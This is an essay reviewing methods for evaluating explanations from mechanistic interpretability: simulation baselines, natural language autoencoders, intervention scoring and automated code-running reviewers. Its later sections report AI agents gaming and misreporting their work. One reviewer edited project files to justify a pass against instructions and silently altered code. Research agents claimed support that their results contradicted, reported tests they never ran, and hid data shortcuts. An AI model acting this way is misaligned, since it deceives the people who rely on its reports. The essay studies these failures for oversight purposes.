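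Simulation has a similar problem. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five most active texts first. For 400 neurons, Chen predicted full activity throughout those five texts and none elsewhere. This rule scored 0.227 on average, while GPT-4's simulator scored 0.160. Chen devised the rule after seeing the data, and GPT-4 couldn't have exploited it because it wasn't given the order of the texts. But a score of 0.160 looks much less impressive when a rule that ignores individual words scores higher.

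### Did the language models use the clues?

The language models on Neuronpedia showed little sign of relying on the centre token. Chen looked for items in which the position clue pointed to the wrong answer and found 16 for each of three models. Eleven were active examples with the centre unmarked, and the models correctly accepted nine or ten of them. The other five were inactive examples with the centre marked, and the models correctly rejected them all.

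Sixteen items are too few to rule out a modest effect. The models also tended to do better on features where counting marks worked better (a rank correlation of about 0.3). The number of marks may have influenced them, or some features may be easier for any method.

Chen also asked whether the clues had changed which explanations looked best, using Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. Jev simulated 49 features on Neuronpedia's short texts and again on longer ones without the position clue. Its average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331, but the rankings of the features remained similar (rank correlation 0.73). The two sets of texts also differed in length and in their mix of active and inactive examples, so the clue may not explain the whole drop. The test covered only one model and one SAE, but it suggests that published rankings may be more trustworthy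 than the scores themselves.

For the longer texts, Chen cut 64-token windows from web pages so the peak could fall anywhere in the window. Each simulator then ran once with the real explanations and once with explanations shuffled between features.

| Simulator | Real explanation | Shuffled explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.019 |

Always predicting activity at the same position scored 0.015 at best, so both simulators were getting useful information from the explanations. Most of Jev's score (0.285 of the 0.331) came from distinguishing tokens within a text, and the rest came from distinguishing active texts from inactive ones. Llama's result is less secure because Chen could not distinguish its performance from the 0.171 scored by using the real activations to choose the best position for each feature.

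Chen proposes reporting every score beside the highest score that a rule ignoring the explanations gets on the same items. A score counts as evidence about an explanation only if it exceeds that baseline and falls to the baseline or below when the explanations are shuffled. By this standard, Neuronpedia's score of 0.838 is almost no evidence of whether the explanations are good or bad, because a rule that ignores them scores 0.979.

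Requiring an explanation to beat a shuffled one seems a sensible minimum and takes little work to apply, but it is a weak test. "Days of the week" would easily beat an explanation taken from a chemistry feature, even if the feature being explained responded only to "Wednesday". To detect that error, the test would need a closer alternative, such as "Wednesday", and texts on which the two explanations make different predictions.

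### Scoring features without explanations

A low score can mean either that the explanation is bad or that the feature has no clear pattern to explain. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) separates these possibilities by testing the feature without an explanation. In its intruder test, a person or model sees five short texts, four on which the feature is active and one on which it isn't, and tries to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

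Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 105 features and were right 64% of the time overall and 78% of the time for the strongest activations. Claude Sonnet 3.5's accuracy on individual features correlated with theirs at 0.83. A faster version of the test uses a small model to convert texts into vectors, then checks whether the active examples lie closer to each other than to inactive ones. Its scores correlated with human accuracy at 0.78, compared with 0.75 for a language model doing the intruder test in the same comparison.

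Paulo and Belrose also give the intruder text about as many marked tokens as the other texts have on average, so counting marks should be less useful for spotting it. The intruder test is a good way to compare SAEs because the results don't depend on how someone prompted the explainer, but it can't show that any particular label is right. A feature that is active on a single word would probably pass easily, so random networks might do well on the test too.

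### Reconstruction in place of prediction

Simulation uses an explanation to predict one number per token, whereas a natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses one to predict a whole activation, the full list of numbers at one layer and one token. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes NLAs trained for three Claude models.

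Of an NLA's two copies of the model under study, the verbalizer receives an activation in the place where a word's embedding would normally go and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and outputs an estimate of the activation. Training then has two stages:

- Claude Opus 4.5 reads several snippets of text and writes what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to go the other way. Without this stage, the verbalizer writes nonsense.
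- Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for explanations from which the reconstructor recovers the activation accurately. Meanwhile, the reconstructor keeps learning from the verbalizer's new explanations. A penalty keeps the writing close to its original style.

If h is the real activation, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average activation, the measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

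fraction explained = 1 − average of ‖h − ĥ‖² / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The NLAs typically reached 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end. A score of 0.7 means the squared error is 30% of the error from guessing the average.

Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural language autoencoders*, reports that the explanations also become more informative as reconstruction improves. The paper supports this with five tests in which the researchers knew what information an activation should contain. Some of the gains were small: the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86% on one classification test.

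Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked some explanations by steering, which means adding a vector to an activation to change the output. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" (and related words to match), ran both versions of the explanation through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

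In another test, a prompt asked for an odd number but also contained code that rewarded even ones, and Claude almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steering with the difference between the two versions increased odd answers more than a random vector did. This is stronger evidence than the rhyme test, because the edited text did not name the desired answer. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers note that it doesn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

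### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld accept these findings but deny that a good reconstruction supports an explanation. They imagine an NLA that describes an activation in two parts. One part lists the apologetic words that the activation goes with, and the other claims that the model has decided to break bad news gently. The list alone may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, deleting the claim about bad news would not change the score. Replacing it with a false claim would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstructed vector.

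Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from explanations. Removing true claims damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but removing false claims on a related topic did more damage than removing unrelated false ones. Šekrst and Geld point out that we would expect this if the reconstructor responds to closeness of topic rather than truth. All the deleted claims were also about the input text, so the experiment did not test any claim about what an activation does.

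*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, from a 2026 research programme, provides a more direct test. It describes two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started from Claude's usual guesses, and the other from guesses Claude had deliberately made false. Claude Opus 4.8 later judged how many of each NLA's claims were true of the text.

| Starting guesses | Fraction explained | True claims |
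|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The reconstructions were almost equally good, although true claims were ten times rarer in one set of explanations. Training also reduced the share of true claims in the honest version, from 21% to 7.6%. Training did remove merely irrelevant material, such as a sentence about destroying Carthage that the researchers had added to every starting guess.

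The false explanations were partly true, which may account for much of the result. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when told to lie. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each guess, which describes the end of the text, still reached 0.67. Larger models also seem to produce more accurate explanations. For Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about the general theme were true, compared with 28% about named entities and 24% about details. Yet the Opus NLA's fraction explained was only 0.61, lower than either Qwen version's. Reconstruction score is evidently a poor guide to which NLA is more truthful.

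Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They write that the training objective doesn't require an explanation to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. They also warn that the verbalizer may infer things the activation doesn't contain, and that an NLA can't reveal the algorithm a model uses. They advise looking for themes that recur over several tokens, treating them as hypotheses and confirming them by other methods. They did this in their case studies. For example, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, the NLA's explanations suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers then found training examples with translated prompts and untranslated answers, which supported the hypothesis.

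This is a good reply for ordinary behaviour. Šekrst and Geld still worry that the other methods may be missing where people most want an NLA, such as when a model might be hiding a goal. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that NLAs mention testing more often when a model is being tested, and less often when prompts are more realistic. Šekrst and Geld answer that a state representing "this prompt looks artificial" would behave the same way as a belief that one is being tested. The experiments show that some internal state tracks the difference, but not that the NLA has described it correctly.

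### From activity to effect

Simulation, detection, fuzzing and reconstruction all test whether a description matches a pattern of activity. To test what a feature causes, a researcher also has to intervene on it and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

Paulo and colleagues automated one version of this, called intervention scoring. They strengthen a feature while the network writes, then measure how much more likely the explanation seems to a language model that reads the result:

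score = average log P(explanation | text with the feature strengthened) − average log P(explanation | ordinary text)

If the explanation is ten times as probable after the intervention, the score is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3. A strong enough intervention can make a network repeat one word, which would be easy to explain, so scores are comparable only between interventions that change the network's predictions by the same amount. Features from a trained sparse autoencoder (SAE) scored higher than random features, and their explanations scored higher than randomly assigned ones.

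Across features, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. One feature in Gemma 2 9B made the model write words about reputation, but the text that activated it had no simple description, and its detection score was 0.6. A reviewer relying on detection would have discarded this feature even though its effect is easy to describe.

The reverse error, in which an explanation predicts activity well but is wrong about the effect, is more dangerous. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 small attend to the same names as head 9.9, but Wang and colleagues found that they lower the scores of those names instead of raising them. The explanation "attends to the name that occurs once" would predict the attention of all three heads about equally well. Someone who concluded that all three copy the name to the output would be wrong about two of them. Testing the explanation on more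 text would not expose the mistake, but ablating each head separately and measuring its direct effect on the name's score would.

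## Reviewing with the code, the logs and new experiments

A reviewer needs the network and working code to ablate a head. With the code, it could also find the two hidden flaws in the invented report on head 9.9: its author kept the 20 most favourable prompts and ablated the wrong head. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, introduces such a reviewer for mechanistic interpretability. The system, MechEvalAgent, runs on Claude Code and works in notebooks that record each piece of code with its output and errors.

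### What MechEvalAgent checks

MechEvalAgent receives a project's plan, code, data and final report, plus a walkthrough of the code. If an AI agent did the research, MechEvalAgent also gets the instructions people gave that agent. Published projects often lack a plan, so for those Bai and colleagues extracted the goals, claims and methods from the paper.

Several specialised agents then answer pass-or-fail questions about the project.

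| Area | Examples of what a pass requires |
|---|---|
| Coherence | The conclusions match the recorded results, the code carries out every step of the plan, the effects are not trivially small, and the key results come with a measure of uncertainty |
| Reproducibility | The code runs and does the computation described, and a fresh attempt gets results within 5% of the originals |
| Generalisation | The finding holds for at least one example in a new model and at least one new input |

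A new session of the same model attempts the replication from the plan and code. It does not see the report, since it could otherwise copy the reported numbers or adjust its work to match them. Another agent compares the two sets of results and looks for signs that the replication relied on remembered findings.

Each evaluation runs three times, and an item passes only if it passes all three runs. Suppose a single run misses a certain flaw 40% of the time and wrongly fails a sound item 5% of the time. If the runs were independent, all three would miss the flaw 6.4% of the time (0.4³), but at least one would fail the sound item 14.3% of the time (1 − 0.95³). Bai and colleagues had some reason to accept this trade-off, because they noticed that Claude Code tended to avoid negative feedback and resolved ambiguities in the checklist in favor of a pass.

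### Results on 30 projects

Bai and colleagues tested MechEvalAgent on 30 projects. In ten, an AI agent had tried to reproduce known results, such as the name-mover circuit. In another ten, an AI agent had explored open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. The other ten were published projects by human researchers. One human expert reviewed each project with the same checklist, which included rerunning the code and trying the finding in a new setting. This took 2.2 hours on average. MechEvalAgent typically took less than 30 minutes to review an AI agent's project and about an hour to review one by human researchers.

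More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility item, and 80% failed at least one coherence item. Many of these failures were missing packages or mismatched array sizes that the research agent fixed a few steps later, so the high failure rates don't mean that most of the findings were wrong. The most common coherence failure was a missing measure of uncertainty, which affected all 20 of the AI agents' projects.

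MechEvalAgent agreed with the human experts on more than 80% of judgements. It caught 67 of the 87 failures the experts identified and reported another 51 that they had not. Most of these 51 concerned reproducibility and generalisation, which take people the longest to check.

Access to the code can also reveal a legitimate reason for a researcher's unexplained choice. In a project on how models represent uncertainty, the human expert criticised the research agent for switching to GPT-2 Medium without giving a reason. MechEvalAgent found that the code switched models only after the intended one failed to load. But the human experts were sometimes better at recognising what a number meant. In a project on multilingual instructions, they noticed that a neuron's reported support value of +0.13 came from one translation task rather than the average over the full task.

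Bai and colleagues also tested two restricted evaluators to find out how much the code mattered. One read only the final report, and the other could read the whole project but not run anything. Their agreement with the human experts averaged about 45%.

This is a large drop, but part of it comes from both restricted evaluators marking far too many items as failed. They apparently did so because they could not confirm that the code ran or that the results recurred. The comparison therefore shows that answering these questions requires running the code. It is weaker evidence that running the code improves judgement on questions a reader could already answer.

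### Two failures in detail

One research agent had looked for the circuit that completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. To test its circuit, it ablated everything else and calculated:

performance retained = score gap with the circuit alone / score gap in the whole model × 100%

Wang and colleagues' circuit had retained 87% of the whole model's score difference between the right name and the wrong one, while the agent's retained −4.2%. For example, if the whole model scored the right name 3.4 higher than the wrong one, the agent's circuit alone would have scored it 0.14 lower. The agent nevertheless wrote that its result "strongly supports" the hypothesis.

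MechEvalAgent failed the project because its conclusion contradicted its results, but passed it on following the plan because the research agent had carried out all five planned steps. Bai and colleagues suspect that the research agent had memorized the published finding and based its conclusion on that. A reader who had the number could have caught the contradiction without running anything. The human expert also objected that the justification was insufficient.

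MechEvalAgent's reasoning was also imperfect. It judged the circuit to be worse than random, but the project had no error bars, and −4.2% is close to the zero expected from a circuit that carries no information about the names.

The other failure was harder to see, and the human expert missed it. A research agent studying how a model completes acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66 between the circuit's scores and the model's. MechEvalAgent's replication got 0.72, a difference of 9%, and the discrepancy appeared in all three runs. It arose because the agent's code used only the first 20 examples, which the agent had not mentioned.

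The difference between 0.66 and 0.72 means little, because a correlation of 0.66 from 20 examples has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.31 to 0.85 if each example contributes one data point. The agent also didn't benefit from the shortcut, since the full data gave a better result. But the discrepancy led MechEvalAgent to find an undisclosed choice that could have mattered a great deal, as such a choice did in the invented report on head 9.9.

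### How much the agreement is worth

Raw agreement of 80% is weak evidence of reliability here, because most items passed and two judges would often agree by chance. Bai and colleagues don't report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, but their counts allow a rough estimate, assuming that each reported failure is one failed checklist item. If agreement was exactly 80%, the 71 disagreements (51 + 20) were a fifth of the judgements, so there were 355 judgements in total.

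| | Human expert fails the item | Human expert passes the item |
|---|---|---|
| MechEvalAgent fails the item | 67 | 51 |
| MechEvalAgent passes the item | 20 | 217 |

Chance agreement would then be 59%, and kappa would be (0.80 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59), or about 0.5. An evaluator that passed every item would have agreed with the human experts 75% of the time. MechEvalAgent is clearly better than that, because it found most of the failures the experts found, but the margin is smaller than its agreement rate suggests.

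Nobody knows how well two human experts would have agreed, because only one reviewed each project. Khan and colleagues' two raters agreed only moderately on whether a validation plan was sound. Bai and colleagues' three experts rated MechEvalAgent's evaluations above 4.7 out of 5 on average, but they were also co-authors of the paper, so they had an interest in the agent's success.

This affects the 51 extra failures most. The high ratings suggest that many are real, but no independent expert confirmed them. Some reflect different readings of the checklist. MechEvalAgent and the human experts agreed only 30% to 40% of the time on whether code was redundant, because MechEvalAgent objected to repeated blocks that the experts accepted. Repeated code doesn't affect whether an explanation is faithful. Requiring all three runs to pass may have added other failures, since agreement rose to 89.4%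 when Bai and colleagues used a majority vote instead. The total is also uncertain, because an appendix gives averages per project that would add up to about 137 failures found only by MechEvalAgent, rather than 51.

If all the reported failures were real, and MechEvalAgent and the human experts had found them independently, the overlap would imply a total of about 153 failures (87 × 118 / 67). MechEvalAgent would have found 77% of them and the experts 57%. But people and models probably overlook some of the same subtle problems, which would make the total higher and both shares lower.

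A reviewer that can run code can also alter the evidence it is judging. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's source files to justify a pass, even though its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues then restricted its access to files and used version control to detect changes. But when told to copy and rerun the exact code, it still occasionally ran only some of the functions or altered its copy without saying so. Its verdict then applies to code the researchers never used. Read-only files are a better safeguard than instructions, and someone should compare the code that ran with the original.

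### What logs and code add

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* offers a cleaner comparison because its projects were labeled as flawed or not. For each of four flaws, it used 200 projects by AI research systems, half with the flaw and half without. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked for the flaw using either each project's paper alone or the paper with its logs and code.

| Flaw | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
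|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leakage of test data into training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selecting results after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the evaluator had the logs and code, its recall rose from 47.0% to 78.3% and its false-positive rate fell from 44.3% to 30.0%. If it had only become more suspicious, both rates would have risen.

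The improvement was largest for leakage and metric misuse, the two flaws that the researchers had to insert by hand because they rarely or never occurred in the research systems' own work. For leakage, the researchers rewrote the code so that the training data included the test data, then changed the logs to match. Inserted flaws may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the gains of 15 to 17 points on the other two flaws may be a better guide. A false-positive rate of 30% is also a practical problem. If one project in five had the flaw, only about 40% of the flagged projects would have it.

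The research systems show why reading the paper isn't enough. The researchers gave one of them, The AI Scientist v2, a task with 20% or 30% of the test labels secretly flipped, so no legitimate method should have scored much above 80% or 70%. It reported 100% in three of 20 runs. The system had sometimes used only part of the data or made up its own dataset, and its papers did not always disclose this. A reader who didn't know about the flipped labels would have had no reason to doubt the score.

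The AI Scientist v2 also chose which experiments to pursue partly by their test results. The researchers offered it five candidate experiments and reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. It chose that candidate 49% of the time, but never did so when the scores were in their original order. The paper would present only the chosen experiment, so a reviewer needs the logs to find out about the other four.

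### Numbers that agree with each other

Scripts can do some of this checking without a model. *CrossAudit* (Dong and Chen, 2026) describes a system in which fixed scripts first check the files from an AI research agent. A model from a different company then reviews the work against a rulebook written by a person, without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning. The model can block work only by citing a rule, and it can't overrule a failed script. Disputes that remain after a few rounds go to a person.

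In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) tested how the scripts and the model complement each other. Dong took 74 scientific programs that passed their tests, ran each one and produced a short report with a results file and a log. Dong then made a second version of each report that contained a fault. In 49 of these, the report, results file and log no longer agreed. In the other 25, Dong wrote the same wrong number into all three.

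| Reports | Flagged by the script that traces numbers to their sources | Flagged by the model in four readings |
|---|---|---|
| 49 with inconsistent numbers | 49 | 49, with the script's findings in its prompt |
| 25 with consistently wrong numbers | 0 | 23 |
| 74 without an inserted fault | 0 | 12 |

The script worked as designed, but it could not flag a wrong number that matched its source because it never calculated what the number should be. The model often did that calculation by hand. In one case, it worked out from the program that the answer should be 1, while the report gave 1,000. Of the model's 23 correct flags, 21 were based on a sound argument and two on faulty arithmetic.

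The model raised 12 flags on reports without an inserted fault. Of these, eight were for real mistakes that Dong had made in preparing the reports, such as a wrong unit label, and four were false alarms. Anyone who measures a reviewer's false-positive rate should therefore read its objections, since some supposedly sound items may be flawed.

Rerunning the programs exposed 70 of the 74 inserted faults. The four it missed changed numbers so close to zero that the differences fell within the comparison's tolerance. For short programs, rerunning the code is an obvious way to catch a made-up result. The model's hand calculations may not extend to larger projects, and a similar study of data tables suggests why. The model found columns in the wrong units that a script had missed, but flagged none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows and none of the 20 in which Dong had shuffled some of the values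 to be predicted. Finding those faults requires comparing many rows, which a script or an analysis can do far more reliably.

### Reading the same code several times

Dong also measured how much an auditor gains from repeated attempts. The study used 110 short programs that passed the tests visible to the model that wrote them but failed hidden tests, and 150 that passed both. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra found 10.7% of the defective programs on average in a single reading and 30.0% in eight readings combined. A program counted as found if the model flagged a serious problem in any reading.

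Eight independent readings with the same chance of finding each defect would have found about 60% of them (1 − 0.893⁸). The actual figure is half that because some defects are much harder to find than others, and further readings mostly find the easier ones again. The share of correct programs flagged also rose, from about 4.5% to 16.0%. Only about 11% of the programs that passed the visible tests were defective, so if all of them got eight readings, fewer than one in five flagged programs would fail the hidden tests.

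Adding other models also caught more defects but flagged more correct programs. Three models, with twenty readings in total, found 48.2% of the defects and flagged 36.0% of the correct programs. A new rule telling GPT-5.6 Terra to look for what the visible tests did not cover had a larger effect. Over eight readings, the share of defects it found rose to 60.9%, but the share of correct programs it flagged rose to 36.7%.

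The task description also affected the model's reviews. On scientific programs, the model at first received the whole research problem, even when the program had to solve only one step. It flagged 68.7% of correct programs, sometimes because they didn't solve the rest of the problem. When Dong rewrote the description to cover only that step, the model flagged 36.0% of correct programs, but recall also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%. A reviewer could make the same mistake by rejecting the claim about head 9.9 because it doesn't explain the whole circuit.

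Two model raters judged that the written specification didn't determine the correct behaviour in 44 of the 57 defective programs that none of the 20 readings flagged. Mechanistic claims are often vague in the same way. The claim "Head 9.9 copies names" omits how often the head does this, in which sentences and after what kind of ablation, so a reviewer may have nothing definite to check the code against.

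An unusual weakness of these studies is that an AI agent running on Claude designed them, ran them and wrote them up under Dong's direction, and no human rated anything. GPT-6 Astra, one of the models under test, reviewed each report. In one study, the auditor read the wrong programs 384 times while every automated check passed. The checks passed because they compared the code across experimental conditions, and every condition used the same wrong program. The agent discovered the mistake only when it noticed that a program's output was the answer the hidden tests were supposed to reject.

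### When the code runs but tests the wrong thing

A reviewer with access to the code can check whether it runs, whether it reproduces the reported numbers, or whether the experiment tests the stated mechanism. The evidence that reviewers can do this reliably is much stronger for some of these checks than for others.

| What the reviewer establishes | How well current reviewers can do it |
|---|---|
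| The code runs | Very well, because the computer gives the answer |
| The numbers recur | Well on small projects, though recurring numbers can still be wrong |
| The experiment tests the stated mechanism | Uncertain, with little evidence from cases where the truth is known |

Confirming that code runs rules out very little. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025), a talk by one of MechEvalAgent's developers, describes an agent whose "validation" code for a circuit only checked whether each component was on the list of components the agent had started with. The code would run without error and pass any circuit made from that list. The talk also describes agents that reported ablations missing from their code, or claimed to have run a causal test when their check was not causal.

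How informative a reproduced number is depends on how the reviewer obtained it. The code behind the invented report has an indexing error, so it would ablate head 8.8 and give the same 9% drop every time. A script would then confirm that the report, results and log all agreed. A reviewer who instead wrote new ablation code from the plan would remove head 9.9 and probably get a different number. MechEvalAgent's replication can catch such errors if the new session doesn't reuse the faulty lines. Its checklist also covers whether the code computes what it should, including correct indexing.

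Suppose the reviewer corrects the index, and the code runs and reproduces the 9% drop. The experiment still shows only that head 9.9 contributes to the right answer. It would give the same result if the head raised the score of any name in that position, or if it passed on a signal that another head used to choose the name. To test whether the head copies the name, the reviewer would have to patch in a different one.

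MechEvalAgent's checklist addresses this in one item, which applies only to projects by AI agents. It requires tests to confirm that every component in a circuit behaves as the plan hypothesised. This is the right requirement, but Khan and colleagues' raters disagreed about whether tests confirmed a hypothesis. Neither Bai and colleagues nor Dong inserted mechanistic experiments that ran correctly but tested the wrong thing, so nobody knows what share of them these reviewers would catch.

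The generalisation items help only indirectly, partly because an explanation can be faithful to GPT-2 small and false of every other network. One successful example in a new model is enough for a pass, and MechEvalAgent may try up to three alternative models or datasets. The extra attempts make a pass more likely, even for a finding that fails in most new settings. Bai and colleagues report that the evaluation sometimes checked only whether early layers played a similar role in another model, which the human experts thought too shallow. Tan notes that human reviewers also disagree about what it means for a finding to generalise.

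Giving a reviewer more tools doesn't guarantee better judgement. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), agents predicted the results of Anthropic's prompt-editing experiments. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that read only the transcript. The agents were predicting behaviour, not reviewing a circuit, but the result is a good reason to measure what each kind of access adds. To test a mechanistic claim, a reviewer would probably use its access best by running an intervention for which the claim and its closest rival predict different results.

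### Review after publication

Even a careful review can become outdated when someone finds a better baseline or a new kind of input. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes that reviewing continue after publication, with researchers posting replications, failed attempts, criticisms and small follow-up experiments on a shared platform. Much of this is now scattered across forums, chat servers and private messages, and some of it disappears.

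Lan and colleagues propose turning the lessons into revisable guidelines. Their early examples include testing a method on randomised networks, trying several sets of prompts when patching activations, and reporting cases where an explanation fails. MechEvalAgent's checklist has no item that specifically requires testing on a randomised network, even though Heap and colleagues found that labels for such networks can score as well as labels for trained ones.

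They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and one of their own examples shows how a reasonable rule can go wrong. To check that every component of a circuit is necessary, a researcher removes each one in turn and tests whether the circuit performs worse. But removing head 9.9 alone from the name-mover circuit might make little difference because other heads compensate, so a reviewer applying the rule mechanically would wrongly call it unnecessary.

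The proposal's most distinctive part is a record of what each claim depends on, including assumptions, experiments and earlier claims. The label "backup name mover", for example, depends on an ablation result and on an assumption that Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu later questioned for many of the heads. With such a record, reviewers could have identified every later paper and answer key that relied on the label, without casting doubt on the ablation result itself.

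No one has yet shown that a community would maintain such a platform, and Lan and colleagues present it as a starting point for debate. Dong and Chen have tried something much narrower with CrossAudit, which stores each verdict with the exact version of the work and the rules the auditor used, so another person can later see what the auditor approved. In a chemistry project that ran a variant of the system, 21 audits raised 23 distinct problems, and later audits confirmed that the research agent had fixed 20 of them. The project had no comparison without the auditor, so it is unclear how many of these problems someone would have caught anyway.

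Dong and Chen say that their system does not certify scientific truth. A record of this kind can prove that an auditor approved a particular version of the code for head 9.9 under a particular set of rules. If the rules never required a test of copying, the record would at least make that omission easy to find.

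## When incompatible explanations pass the same tests

Even an unbiased reviewer that runs every experiment correctly and never reasons badly could approve two contradictory explanations of the same network, as long as both predict the result of every test it runs. Greater care would not help it choose, because none of its results distinguish between them.

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if its value could be determined from enough data. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to mechanistic explanations, calling an explanation identifiable under a set of tests if no incompatible explanation also passes them. To find out how often this holds, they trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation.

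### Thousands of explanations for one logic gate

Their simplest network computes "exclusive or" (XOR). It receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each.

Méloux and colleagues tried two common research strategies on the network. One is to find a circuit and then interpret it. They searched every sub-network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as "both inputs are 1", and accepted a reading if a threshold on the neuron's activation separated the cases correctly. Each circuit had 536 valid readings on average, for a total of 45,543.

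The other strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that could hold their intermediate steps. To pass, a neuron had to respond to activation patching exactly as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed, and the search found 159 different ways to place them in the network.

A circuit from another of their XOR networks shows where so many readings come from. It has two neurons in each hidden layer and 24 valid readings. Four of those readings agree about every hidden neuron:

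| Inputs | Neuron 1: "not both are 1" | Neuron 2: "neither is 1" | Neuron 3: "the inputs match" | Neuron 4: "the inputs differ" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The readings differ only in what the output neuron does. Neurons 3 and 4 have opposite values on every ordinary input, so no such input can show whether the output neuron is copying neuron 4, reversing neuron 3 or combining the two. A researcher could distinguish these possibilities with two patches. The first would run the network on 0, 1 but give neuron 3 its value from 0, 0, so that neurons 3 and 4 are both on. The second would run it on 0, 0 but give neuron 3 its value from 0, 1, so that both are off.

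| What the output neuron does | Output with both on | Output with both off |
|---|---|---|
| Copies neuron 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reverses neuron 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Gives 1 if neuron 4 is on and neuron 3 is off | 0 | 0 |
| Gives 1 if neuron 4 is on or neuron 3 is off | 1 | 1 |

Each row makes a different pair of predictions, so at most one reading would survive.

Patching doesn't always show which explanation is correct, since the 159 placements had already passed a patching test. Some of the competing explanations, however, differ only superficially. In the network with the 24 readings, two of the algorithms that passed were "at least one input is 1, but not both" and "it is not the case that both or neither are 1". These are the same logic with the 0s and 1s of the intermediate steps swapped, and they used the same neurons. The differences are substantive when placements assign a step to different neurons.

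As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. The numbers fell when networks were trained on several gates at once, at least up to four. This gives some hope for language models, which use the same components for many tasks. But a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

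No researcher would propose most of these explanations, so the counts exaggerate the practical problem. The counts matter more when an AI system generates hypotheses in bulk and keeps those that pass the tests.

### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), also led by Méloux, argues that this lack of identifiability underlies many of the field's failures. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Interpretability methods have similarly produced convincing explanations of networks with random weights.

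The paper's remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should state which questions they are asking of the network, including which interventions, which explanations they would consider, and how they measure error. An explanation's score is then:

average error = average over the questions of the distance between the network's answer and the explanation's answer

If several explanations share the lowest error, researchers should report all of them. When some explanation fits perfectly, adding questions can only shrink the set of perfect fits.

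The paper gives an example in which neurons A and B both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if either neuron is on. Circuits with only A, only B, or both all reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly. If A is forced on while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit without A predicts 0. Forcing B on rules out the circuit without B, leaving only the circuit with both neurons. GPT-2 small poses a similar problem, because ablating its three name movers barely changed the output. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits, and the paper calls finding them an open problem.

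Like Heap and colleagues, the paper recommends running the same method on randomised versions of the network. It turns the comparison into a statistical test:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048. The paper demonstrates the test on BERT, an older language model, by training simple classifiers to tell from its activations whether a film review was positive. The classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer. But the test could not distinguish them at any layer from classifiers trained on 100 randomised copies of BERT, so their accuracy was poor evidence of anything BERT had learned.

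This comparison, which the paper calls "a low bar", catches false alarms but can't distinguish between explanations that all beat the random networks.

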